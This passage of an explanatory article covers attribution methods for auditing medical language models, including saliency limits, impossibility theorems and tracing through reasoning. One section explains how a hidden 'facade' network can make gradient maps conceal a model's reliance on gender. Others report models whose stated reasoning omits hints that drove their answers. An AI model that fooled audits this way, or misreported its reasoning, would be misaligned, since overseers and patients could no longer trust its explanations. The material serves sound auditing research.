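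All four results are correct. A clinician who learns that the crackles were a charting error needs the result of deleting one finding, which is that the answer doesn't change. An auditor checking whether the model uses the findings at all needs the result of deleting both. Neither can learn this from the integrated gradients score of 0.5. If $a$ were 3 instead of 1, "fever" would get 0.75 and "crackles" 0.25, even though "crackles" alone would still produce the full output.

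### Combinations of drugs

Some drugs that are safe alone are dangerous together. Sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, and nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain, can together cause a severe drop in blood pressure. Let $a$ be 1 if the prompt mentions sildenafil and 0 otherwise, let $b$ be the same for nitroglycerin, and let the output be the model's score for "unsafe". The table compares three models that treat the pair differently.

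| Output | One drug alone | Both drugs | Integrated gradients, each drug | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.17 |

Only the first model has learned that the danger comes from combining the two drugs. The third would warn every patient who takes either drug. Yet integrated gradients gives each drug 0.5 in all three models, so their maps are identical.

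The last column comes from Integrated Hessians, a method that Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced for pairs of features. One feature's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to that score and find out how much of it is due to the other feature:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

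Here $x$ is the input and $x'$ the baseline. A positive $\Gamma_{ij}$ means that the two features do more together than separately, and a negative one means that their effects overlap. The third function has a sharp corner where this second derivative doesn't exist, so the method needs a slightly rounded version. The value −0.17 is the limit as the rounding shrinks.

Interaction scores need careful reading too. For $ab$, Integrated Hessians also gives each drug a "main effect" of 0.25, although neither drug has any effect alone. Running the model on all four combinations is easier to interpret:

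$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This gives 1, 0 and −1 for the three models. Testing every combination is difficult because a list of 20 drugs has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so an auditor would normally test only those that a pharmacist considers important. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists other methods that score pairs of tokens or whole spans of text.

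Interactions between features can also leave a map blank. Janizek and colleagues trained a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is present and low otherwise. Integrated gradients gave the same scores when both features were present as when neither was, even though two strong effects were canceling out in the first case.

### Negated findings

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the way meaning depends on combinations of words as the main difficulty of scoring tokens in text. The phrase "no chest pain" is a common clinical example. Suppose a model's lead of "Angina" over "Reflux" is 2.5 with "chest pain" in the prompt, 0.5 with no mention of the symptom, and −0.5 with "no chest pain". Deleting the whole phrase "no chest pain" then raises the lead by 1.0, but deleting only "no" raises it by 3.0, because the prompt now describes a patient with chest pain.

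A map for this prompt might give "chest pain" a positive score and "no" a larger negative one. A reader who sees "chest pain" in red could think the model ignored the negation, even though it processed the phrase correctly. Adding up the signed scores for the phrase helps, and comparing the three versions of the prompt shows whether the model accounted for the negation. In Janizek and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, a transformer rated "this movie was not bad" as positive. The interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive, although "bad" itself was negative. A simpler network rated the sentence as negative and had mostly learned negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "not".

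Models misread some negations. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) describes a patient with dementia who says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". When the prompt used the clinical phrase "no hallucinations", 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. When it used the patient's own words, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. A high score for "phantoms" would suggest that the denial caused the error, but an auditor would have to remove or rephrase the denial to confirm this.

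### Findings that are not in the prompt

Unlike a denied symptom, a symptom that the prompt never mentions has no tokens to score. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) gives the example of a patient with cough, cold and fever but no sputum or chills, who probably has flu and not pneumonia. It calls sputum and chills "pertinent negatives" because their absence is necessary for the diagnosis. If the prompt lists only cough, cold and fever, a map can score those three words, but it cannot show that adding "sputum and chills" would change the answer. To find that out, the auditor has to add the words and run the model again.

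Models can also invent details that the prompt leaves out. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models on medical questions that gave no demographic details but ended with an added sentence asking for attention to diversity, equity and inclusion. All 47 sometimes invented a detail about the patient, such as a race, an age or poor access to care, and in some cases this changed the option they recommended. Even if a map gave the added sentence a high score, it could not score an invented race, because no word in the prompt states it.

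### Cues to sex, race and ethnicity

*MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a case in which adding one descriptor of race or ethnicity changed the diagnosis OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave for a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a dry cough. The paper selected its clearest cases, so they do not show how often this happens.

An auditor therefore can't conclude from a low score for "Black" or "woman" that the answer doesn't depend on race or sex, because other words may carry the same information. If a note contains "she", "her" and "hysterectomy", the word "woman" may be as redundant as one of the two findings in the pneumonia example, and could score zero even when the answer depends heavily on the patient's sex.

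The name of a disease can be enough to make a model assume the patient's sex. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to describe patients with multiple sclerosis. It made 94 percent of them women, compared with about 76 percent of real patients in the United States. The researchers then used activation patching at layer 18 to replace the feed-forward output at the end of the disease's name with the output for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male". At double strength, this made every patient a man. The output for "prostate" in "prostate cancer" had the same effect once amplified, so the model must represent the patient's sex even when the prompt names only the disease.

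Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether this representation affects clinical judgments. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, and patched in the model's internal vector for "Male" or "Female". The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for the female version. In a similar test of race, it predicted a risk 8.25 points more often for the Black version than for the white one. Each comparison used identical prompts, so their wording could not account for the difference. The experiment shows how such information affects the model's predictions, but not how often the model infers a patient's sex or race from an ordinary note.

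Race was harder to locate than sex. Patching a single layer had less effect, and patching several neighboring layers at once worked better.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for race in discharge summaries, only 4.3 percent of which mentioned it. One feature in Gemma-2-9B distinguished Black from white patients with a ROC-AUC of 0.72. It responded to "African American", but in the two Gemma models they studied, such features also responded to words about incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use. When they raised the feature's activation, the share of patients whom the model judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 80 percentage points. Raising a feature for white patients increased that share by only 9 points. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race.

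Even scores for internal features can miss this kind of dependence. Ahsan and Wallace wrote matching notes about Black and white patients for tasks such as judging the need for pain medication. In every task, the stated race significantly changed the lead of "Yes" over "No". But when they set all the features they had identified as racial to zero, the lead changed by at most 2.9 percent. They suggest that in realistic notes the model spreads information about race over many features and mixes it with clinical concepts.

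Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared direct mentions of race with indirect cues such as "Pt required a Spanish interpreter" and found that they involved partly different neurons. When Llama-3.1-8B had to guess a patient's race from a sentence that gave only a language or a country, it classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Changing the neurons linked to explicit racial terms eliminated this error in the misclassified cases, while changing those linked to indirect cues only reduced it. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnoses.

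The relevant cue may even be the style of a whole story. Singh and colleagues had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: one clinical, one focused on money and work problems, and one focused on family and tradition. They told the model not to use demographic labels, and an automated check confirmed that the medical facts were still there. Twelve open models answered 63.5 percent of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, but 54.6 and 53.1 percent in the other two. Voice alone may not explain the difference, because the retellings in those two voices were more than twice as long and often added details. Whatever the cause, it was spread over 200 or 300 words, each of which could have a tiny score.

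Comparing two versions of a note is therefore a fair test of dependence on race or sex only if the auditor changes all the cues together, including names, pronouns and history, and keeps the findings the same. If the answers differ, the attribute matters in that case, regardless of any single word's score.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in *PNAS*) proves that a large group of methods has a more general problem than these examples show. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

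The theorem applies to questions about how the model's output would change if one feature changed by a limited amount, such as whether a higher glucose reading would raise or lower the predicted risk. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies outside the range the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with piecewise linear behavior outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

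Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behavior when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Both are worst-case values over all possible models. A test with a guaranteed sensitivity of 80 percent can guarantee a specificity of at most 20 percent, which is no better than ignoring the scores and answering "yes" at random 80 percent of the time.

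To illustrate the proof, consider models with a single feature, whose baseline is 0 and current value is 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current value, and keeps rising. Model B's output also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.5 at the halfway point, falls to 1 at the current value and keeps falling. Completeness forces the score to be 1 for both models, because both outputs have risen by 1 since the baseline. Yet a slight increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The general proof pairs any score with any local behavior by changing the model only outside the range of interest.

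The result is about worst cases, so the scores could still be informative for models that developers train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments didn't include language models. Words are discrete, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

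Several things remain possible. Integrated gradients still correctly divides up the total change from the baseline, which is a different question. A plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behavior exactly. And an auditor can always run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. For a model whose slope never exceeds $L$, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test with no false alarms and a sensitivity of

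$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $\delta$ sets the size of the range and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change worth detecting. If the fraction is 0.1, then 20 runs detect the change with a probability of 88 percent. The cost grows quickly when many features vary at once. One of their examples, with ten features, needs roughly 20,000 runs. Clinical questions are often much smaller, since an auditor may have only six doses to compare and can try them all.

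Two other theorems concern features that tend to occur together, as symptoms often do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem. In the pneumonia example, the group of fever and crackles would get the full score of 1. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a proof checked by the program Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, two equally accurate models might rely on different symptoms of the same disease. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it is not stable. A fixed ranking is unfaithful to one of the models unless it ties the two symptoms, which makes it incomplete.

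### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on a small network that sorted news articles by topic, taking the 11 words each method ranked highest in each article. The lists from the plain gradient and from gradient times input shared 61 percent of their words. But for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 percent of the top words had the same rank in both lists.

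Agreement on rank is a strict measure. If one method's top three words are "crackles", "fever" and "cough", and another's are "exam", "crackles" and "fever", the lists share two words but agree on no rank. Some disagreement is also expected because the methods measure different things, as they did for the two redundant findings. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a score has meaning only in relation to the question it was set up to answer. On this view, an auditor should choose the question first and then the method that fits it.

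The methods answer different questions, but their disagreement also comes partly from biases toward certain positions and tokens. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested methods on meaningless sequences of periods and commas. The plain gradient was strongly biased toward the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients tended to score periods higher than commas. Such biases could also affect a clinical map, for instance by raising the score of whichever symptom comes first. Reordering the symptoms in the prompt would reveal this.

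Another response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that the methods agree more. This makes maps more consistent, but several methods can agree and all be wrong. When methods disagree, people often lack a good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, and 86 percent of the responses either relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

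### Gradients trained to mislead

A developer with something to hide can also manipulate the map. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small "facade" network to have large gradients on irrelevant words while favoring no answer. They then merged it with an ordinary classifier by adding the two outputs:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + g(x)$$

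The classifier $f$ determines the predictions, while the facade $g$ determines the gradients. This is possible because a function can have tiny values and a steep slope. For example, $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10.

For a model that rated film reviews, the merged network gave the same prediction as the original 99 percent of the time, but the share of reviews in which the first word had the highest gradient score rose from 8.3 percent to 99.5 percent. The researchers also built a classifier that relied on gender to tell surgeons from physicians in short biographies. Gradient scores for pronouns such as "he" and "her" were 15 percent above the average word's score in the original classifier and 56 percent below it after the merger, so a saliency map would have hidden the reliance on gender.

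The attack mostly failed against integrated gradients, because the method adds up changes in the output along a path and the facade hardly changes the output. In the film reviews, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 2.2 percent of cases before the merger and 2.8 percent after. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 47.8 percent.

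The researchers warn that a developer could disguise the merged weights, so inspecting them may not reveal the facade. Retraining the model might remove it, but the auditor would then be examining a different model. Misleading gradients don't affect methods that use only the model's outputs, although other tricks can fool some of those methods. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods that are as different as possible. For the biographies, an auditor could swap "he" and "she" and check whether the predicted profession changes.

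## Long answers, reasoning models and models without gradient access

Swapping "he" and "she" is an easy check when a model answers in one word. But many current models first write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the decision token can attend either directly to "crackles" in the prompt or to something the model wrote because of that word. Many companies also keep their models' weights private, so outside users can't compute gradients.

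### When the reasoning already names pneumonia

Suppose a model answers the pneumonia prompt with "These findings suggest an infection, probably pneumonia. The most likely diagnosis is", followed by "Pneumonia". An ordinary map for the final word might place 80 percent of the score on the earlier "pneumonia", 10 percent on "infection", 5 percent each on "fever" and "crackles", and nothing on "cough". A clinician would mainly learn from this map that the model repeated its earlier diagnosis.

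The map correctly describes only what would happen if the prompt changed and the written reasoning stayed the same. If "Pneumonia" leads "Bronchitis" by 6.0, deleting "crackles" and keeping the reasoning might lower the lead to 5.8, because the reasoning still contains "probably pneumonia". If the auditor deletes "crackles" and lets the model write its reasoning again, the model might write "probably bronchitis" and the lead might fall to −3.0. The second test is closer to what a clinician means by asking whether the crackles mattered.

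In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by applying AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B as it looked for several facts scattered through a long text. The model's own words received about 80 percent of the attribution score when it answered directly and over 90 percent when it reasoned first. AttnLRP also ranked the prompt's words less accurately when the model reasoned. The highest-scoring tenth of input tokens contained 26 percent of the key tokens without reasoning and 9 percent with it, although the model answered correctly both times.

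*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found a similar shift within single answers, where the first generated tokens depended strongly on the prompt and later ones increasingly on text the model had already generated. An auditor may therefore learn more by explaining the first mention of the disease than by explaining the last.

### Finding where the model settles on an answer

Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, introduced a cheap way to watch a prediction develop. Each position in these models can attend only to earlier text, so a classifier's output at position $i$ is roughly its prediction for a text that stops there. The score of a token is the change it brings:

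$$\phi_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$$

where $p_i$ is the logit of the chosen class at position $i$. If the logit for pneumonia is 0.2 before "crackles" and 1.5 after it, "crackles" scores 1.3. One forward pass gives all the scores, but they depend on the order of the words. A slower version masks random parts of the text over several passes to approximate Shapley values. Both did significantly better than earlier methods on GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, which the researchers had trained for seven classification tasks.

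Progressive inference doesn't trace influence through generated text, and it needs a model that predicts a class at every position. At "crackles", a generative model predicts the next word, such as "on", rather than a diagnosis. An auditor could adapt the idea by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence, adding "The most likely diagnosis is" and recording the lead. The auditor would then explain the sentence where the lead jumps.

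*Thought Anchors* (2025) tests each sentence more directly, by comparing the final answers of 100 continuations that follow either the sentence or one with a different meaning. The most influential sentences were typically those in which the model planned or backtracked. In a diagnosis, the most influential sentence might therefore be "But that would not explain the fever", which names no disease. Generating so many continuations for every sentence takes a lot of compute. AttriCoT, introduced in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), uses log-probabilities instead. It needs no gradients, and its number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of sentences or other units.

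### Passing credit back through the model's own words

Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace the reasoning back to the patient's findings in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* by making a map for every generated token or sentence, not only for the answer. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and divides each map by its total, so the shares add up to one. In the pneumonia example, the shares might be as follows.

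| Generated word | fever | cough | crackles | infection | pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infection | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | | |
| pneumonia, in the reasoning | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Pneumonia, as the answer | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Answer, traced to the prompt | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | | |

"Crackles" receives 0.05 directly and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 through the earlier "pneumonia", so its total is 0.45. "Cough" rises from 0 to 0.25. If $A$ is the table of direct shares, the totals over all paths are

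$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers the paths through one intermediate word, $A^3$ those through two, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The result always attributes the whole answer to the prompt, even when the prompt had little influence. If the model writes "infection" for nearly every patient, "fever" and "cough" still divide that word's whole share between them. Dropping negative scores also removes evidence against pneumonia. Walker and Ewetz kept both rules because passing negative scores along many steps makes the totals unstable, and relaxing either rule made the maps less faithful.

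The researchers tested CAGE with five ways of making the underlying maps. On math problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the score. CAGE improved this proportion in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average, but most of the gain came from maps based on removing sentences. With integrated gradients on Qwen3-8B, the proportion stayed at 0.58. CAGE also won all 80 deletion comparisons in the main results, usually by a modest margin. For integrated gradients on Llama-3 8B, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) fell from 0.474 to 0.412 on questions that combine several facts.

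A separate map for every generated token is slow. Pan and colleagues note that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours for one response of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, handles a whole span of text at once. In an attention head, the vector $v_j$ that position $j$ sends is the same for every receiving position $i$, so the contribution of $j$ to a span $S$ is

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{i,j}$$

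The program adds up the attention weights first and processes each $v_j$ only once. It then repeats the calculation with the reasoning as the target, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first round. The method was over 130 times faster than existing ones, and a single extra round improved faithfulness. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) instead adds up direct and indirect influence across the whole reasoning trace, in models that take both images and text as input.

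FlashTrace scores a word by how much the size of the target's internal vector would shrink without it. Like gradient norms, these scores have no sign. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, restored the sign. DeltaTrace runs the model on the same written response twice, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt words replaced by an end-of-text token. One backward pass then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those words. In place of each gradient it uses the slope of a straight line between the two runs:

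$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

where $a$ is a number entering an operation, $h$ is the result, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the real and the masked prompt. In the earlier saturation example, this slope is 0.5, the same as the average that integrated gradients found along its path. The word scores add up exactly to the measured difference, without dozens of steps.

On Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues measured how much of the known evidence each method ranked near the top. The table gives percentages.

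| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 items in distracting text | 21.5 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| Look up 8 items in distracting text | 7.6 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Follow a chain of variables | 79.0 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| Combine facts, all supporting sentences found | 87.5 | 75.0 | 85.4 |

DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total on 16 examples and FlashTrace took 12.2, with similar memory use. The drop from 67 percent with two items to 14 percent with eight is a concern for diagnoses that depend on many findings, though the ranking could keep only a tenth of the tokens in both tasks.

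DeltaTrace's usual target, the log-probability of the whole response, can also give misleading scores in medicine. If a prompt gives the patient's age as 52 and the reasoning begins by repeating it, masking "52" makes that part of the response much less likely, so the age gets a high score even if it didn't affect the diagnosis. Choosing only the final "Pneumonia" as the target brings back the first problem, because the fixed reasoning still includes the disease's name when the findings are masked. The first mention of the disease is probably the best compromise.

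The same loss of credit occurs in conversations. A patient might mention a penicillin allergy in the first message, and the model might later write "given your antibiotic restrictions" and recommend another drug. A map of the recommendation may credit only the model's own phrase and miss the patient's message. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each of the model's turns back through the text before it. On TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, this raised the share of correct source turns found from 18 to 87 percent when the scores came from average attention. But tracing also reached 76.5 percent with a text-matching method that doesn't use the model's internals. Finding the right source is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, since a program can often guess the source of a fact from the text alone.

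### Explaining a closed model by editing its prompt

The user of a closed commercial model can still change the prompt and compare the answers. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, built a framework called MExGen for doing this with long documents. It works as follows:

1. A language parser splits the document into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. The user can exclude parts such as instructions and punctuation.
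2. The program drops one or more of these units and sends the shortened text to the model.
3. It measures how much each new output differs from the original one.
4. It calculates a score for every unit, splits only the highest-scoring units into smaller ones, and repeats the process.

The simplest way to calculate the scores is to leave out one unit at a time. Another, C-LIME, drops a few units together and fits a linear model to the results:

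$$S \approx \sum_{s=1}^{d} \xi_s z_s$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the new output to the original, $d$ is the number of units, $z_s$ is 1 if the program kept unit $s$ and 0 if it dropped it, and $\xi_s$ is the unit's score. C-LIME sometimes drops two units at once, so it can credit two findings that are each enough for the diagnosis, while leaving out one unit at a time would miss them.

C-LIME needs about five to ten model calls per unit, while LIME, the older method it adapts, makes thousands by default. At ten calls per unit, a discharge summary of 40 sentences with 20 words each takes 400 calls. Splitting the top three sentences into eight phrases each leaves 61 units and adds 610 calls, for a total of about 1,000. Scoring all 800 words at the same rate would take 8,000 calls. Leaving out one unit at a time needs about 100 calls for both rounds and was nearly as faithful in the tests.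 With Llama-3 8B answering questions about short passages, leaving out one unit at a time scored 54.9 on a deletion test, compared with 56.4 for C-LIME and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP, an existing tool.

If the provider reveals log-probabilities, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original output. Otherwise it compares the texts, for example by the similarity of their embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. The two approaches rank units differently, with an average rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.58 in the two settings that Monteiro Paes and colleagues report in detail. They still recommend BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, as the best substitute for log-probabilities in their tests.

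These tests used news summaries and general questions. In medicine, text similarity could miss the most important difference, since "Pneumonia is likely" and "Pneumonia is unlikely" share nearly all their words, as do "5 mg" and "50 mg". It is safer to ask for a one-word diagnosis and count how often the model gives it over repeated runs, but these counts are noisy. With 20 runs per version, a fall from 90 to 80 percent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

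Asking the model which parts of the text mattered takes less compute but is less reliable. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, ranked the parts of news articles by their importance to its own summaries. On the deletion test, its rankings scored 10.5 and 13.5 on two datasets, while C-LIME scored 12.7 and 14.1. The gap was much larger for a smaller model, Granite-3.3 8B, whose rankings scored 9.5 on the first dataset, compared with 18.9 for C-LIME when it could use log-probabilities.

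Perturbation also lets a hospital check a model without relying on the developer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend that the outside party choose the edits itself and be allowed many model calls, which makes it harder for a developer to hide unwanted behavior.

### Removing steps from the stated reasoning

The reasoning a closed model shows may not describe how the model reached its answer, even if it looks like an explanation. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that when training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning just has to help produce that answer.

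In *Faithful or Just Plausible*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking three widely used closed models medical questions. They removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed, moved the answers to different positions, and added external hints. Steps in the stated reasoning often had no causal effect on the answer. The models readily followed the hints without acknowledging them. Moving the answers had little effect, whereas Gemma 3 4B's triage accuracy depended on which letter stood for which option.

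A reasoning step can be accurate even if removing it doesn't change the model's answer. If the auditor removes "The crackles suggest pneumonia", the prompt still mentions the crackles, and the model can draw the same conclusion again. The step and the finding are then redundant, like fever and crackles when either is enough. Removing both would show whether the answer depends on the crackles at all. The hints are stronger evidence against the stated reasoning, because in those cases they influenced the answer and the explanation left them out. If a referral note says "I suspect bronchitis", an auditor should rerun the case without that sentence, whether or not the model's reasoning mentions it.

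*Walk the Talk* (2025) changed concepts in 30 medical exam questions, such as a test result, and checked whether the concepts with the largest effects on a model's answers were those its explanations presented as influential. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, with a 90 percent interval of 0.18 to 0.77, and two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower. Clinical tests tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations didn't consistently reflect this. The result doesn't show that stronger models generally give less faithful explanations, because the study used only 30 questions and all three models are now old.

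### Asking one language model to score another's words

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, used GPT-4o to explain the predictions of a small classifier, based on BioLinkBERT, that judges whether a medical study is methodologically rigorous. GPT-4o could mask any tokens and receive the classifier's new prediction. It first masked each token separately, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, and finally gave each token an importance score.

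The researchers compared its scores with those from SHAP and integrated gradients on 200 studies, using a deletion test that masks supporting and opposing tokens separately.

| Method | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, shown the tokens | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o, shown only their positions | 0.025 |

GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with those of the other two methods. Deleting tokens it had marked as evidence against rigor had, on average, the opposite of the expected effect. GPT-4o also cost much more to run, while integrated gradients was the fastest method.

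GPT-4o was given the effect of masking each token individually. A few lines of code could have subtracted each result from the original prediction and produced a usable ranking. GPT-4o probably failed because it had to keep track of hundreds of numbers and turn them into scores. The study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a current model might do far better, especially if it wrote a program for the calculation. With such a program, though, the scores would come from an ordinary perturbation method.

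In this study, the language model was no substitute for gradients when they were available. With a closed model, a program can make the edits and calculate the scores, as MExGen does. A language model could save clinicians time by suggesting replacements, such as "clear lungs on exam", for them to approve.

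## How clinicians judge and use highlighted words

Clinicians usually see word scores as highlighted text, which they compare with what they would have picked out themselves. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people and models pick out the same parts of a case.

### Trainees and models rate the same sentences

The researchers drew 2,000 multiple-choice questions about individual patients from four collections. MMLU and Medbullets contain exam-style questions, JAMA Clinical Challenge contains difficult real cases, and MedXpertQA has questions with ten answer options instead of four.

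Thirty-six physician trainees, all medical students or further along, answered the questions and then marked each sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. At least three trainees worked on each question. The researchers threw out the labels of anyone who answered wrongly, which was more than half of them, and averaged the rest. They kept 1,300 questions that had at least one sentence of low or no relevance.

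GPT-4o labelled the sentences under the same instructions. For three open models, the researchers used ContextCite, which scores sentences without gradients, much as C-LIME does. If the trainees had marked eight sentences as highly relevant, for example, the researchers took the eight with the highest ContextCite scores and counted how many were in both sets.

| Model | Source of the ratings | Agreement with trainees |
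|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | ContextCite | 65.9% |
| Qwen-14B | ContextCite | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | Its own labels | 47.7% |
| Qwen-72B | ContextCite | 44.9% |

These figures are hard to judge without a comparison with chance. If trainees mark 10 of 20 sentences as highly relevant, 10 sentences picked at random will include five of those on average.

More accurate models also didn't necessarily agree more with the trainees. On the MMLU questions, Qwen-72B answered 89.3 percent correctly and had 26.9 percent agreement with the trainees, while Llama-70B answered 77.9 percent correctly and had 70.7 percent agreement.

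### What a disagreement can mean

Agreement with physicians measures plausibility, because the trainees' labels describe only how people solve the question. Low agreement could mean that the model relies on the wrong sentences, or that it relies on the right ones but ContextCite scored them badly. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite doesn't always capture which sentences matter. ContextCite's average score fell from about 0.33 at the start of a case to 0.22 a tenth of the way in and then stayed nearly flat, while the trainees' ratings varied much more across the text.

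Suppose a map for the pneumonia patient highlights "recently returned from Arizona", which a physician considers irrelevant. The auditor can delete the trip and run the model again. If the answer doesn't change, the map is probably poor, although another finding may be keeping the answer the same. If the answer does change, the map was right that the model relied on the trip, and whether it should have is a medical question. The physician may be wrong, since valley fever, a fungal lung infection, is common in Arizona.

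### Removing the sentences that trainees found unimportant

The researchers then deleted every sentence that the trainees had not marked as highly relevant and asked the questions again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| | MMLU | JAMA | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 → 96.4 | 68.5 → 78.7 | 74.5 → 84.1 | 16.4 → 41.2 |
| Qwen-72B | 89.3 → 92.2 | 57.9 → 67.9 | 62.4 → 67.6 | 16.2 → 27.0 |
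| Llama-70B | 77.9 → 92.2 | 48.1 → 66.8 | 48.7 → 69.6 | 14.9 → 21.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.8 → 66.3 | 51.4 → 52.8 | 40.9 → 44.2 | 18.9 → 21.1 |
| Trainees | 84.2 → 89.3 | 55.2 → 64.5 | 65.8 → 76.4 | 23.5 → 59.5 |

The trainees' second round covered only 248 questions, and nearly every score rose. The labels came only from trainees who had found the right answer, so the remaining sentences may be a clue to it. A hospital couldn't count on the same gain, since nobody has such labels for a new patient.

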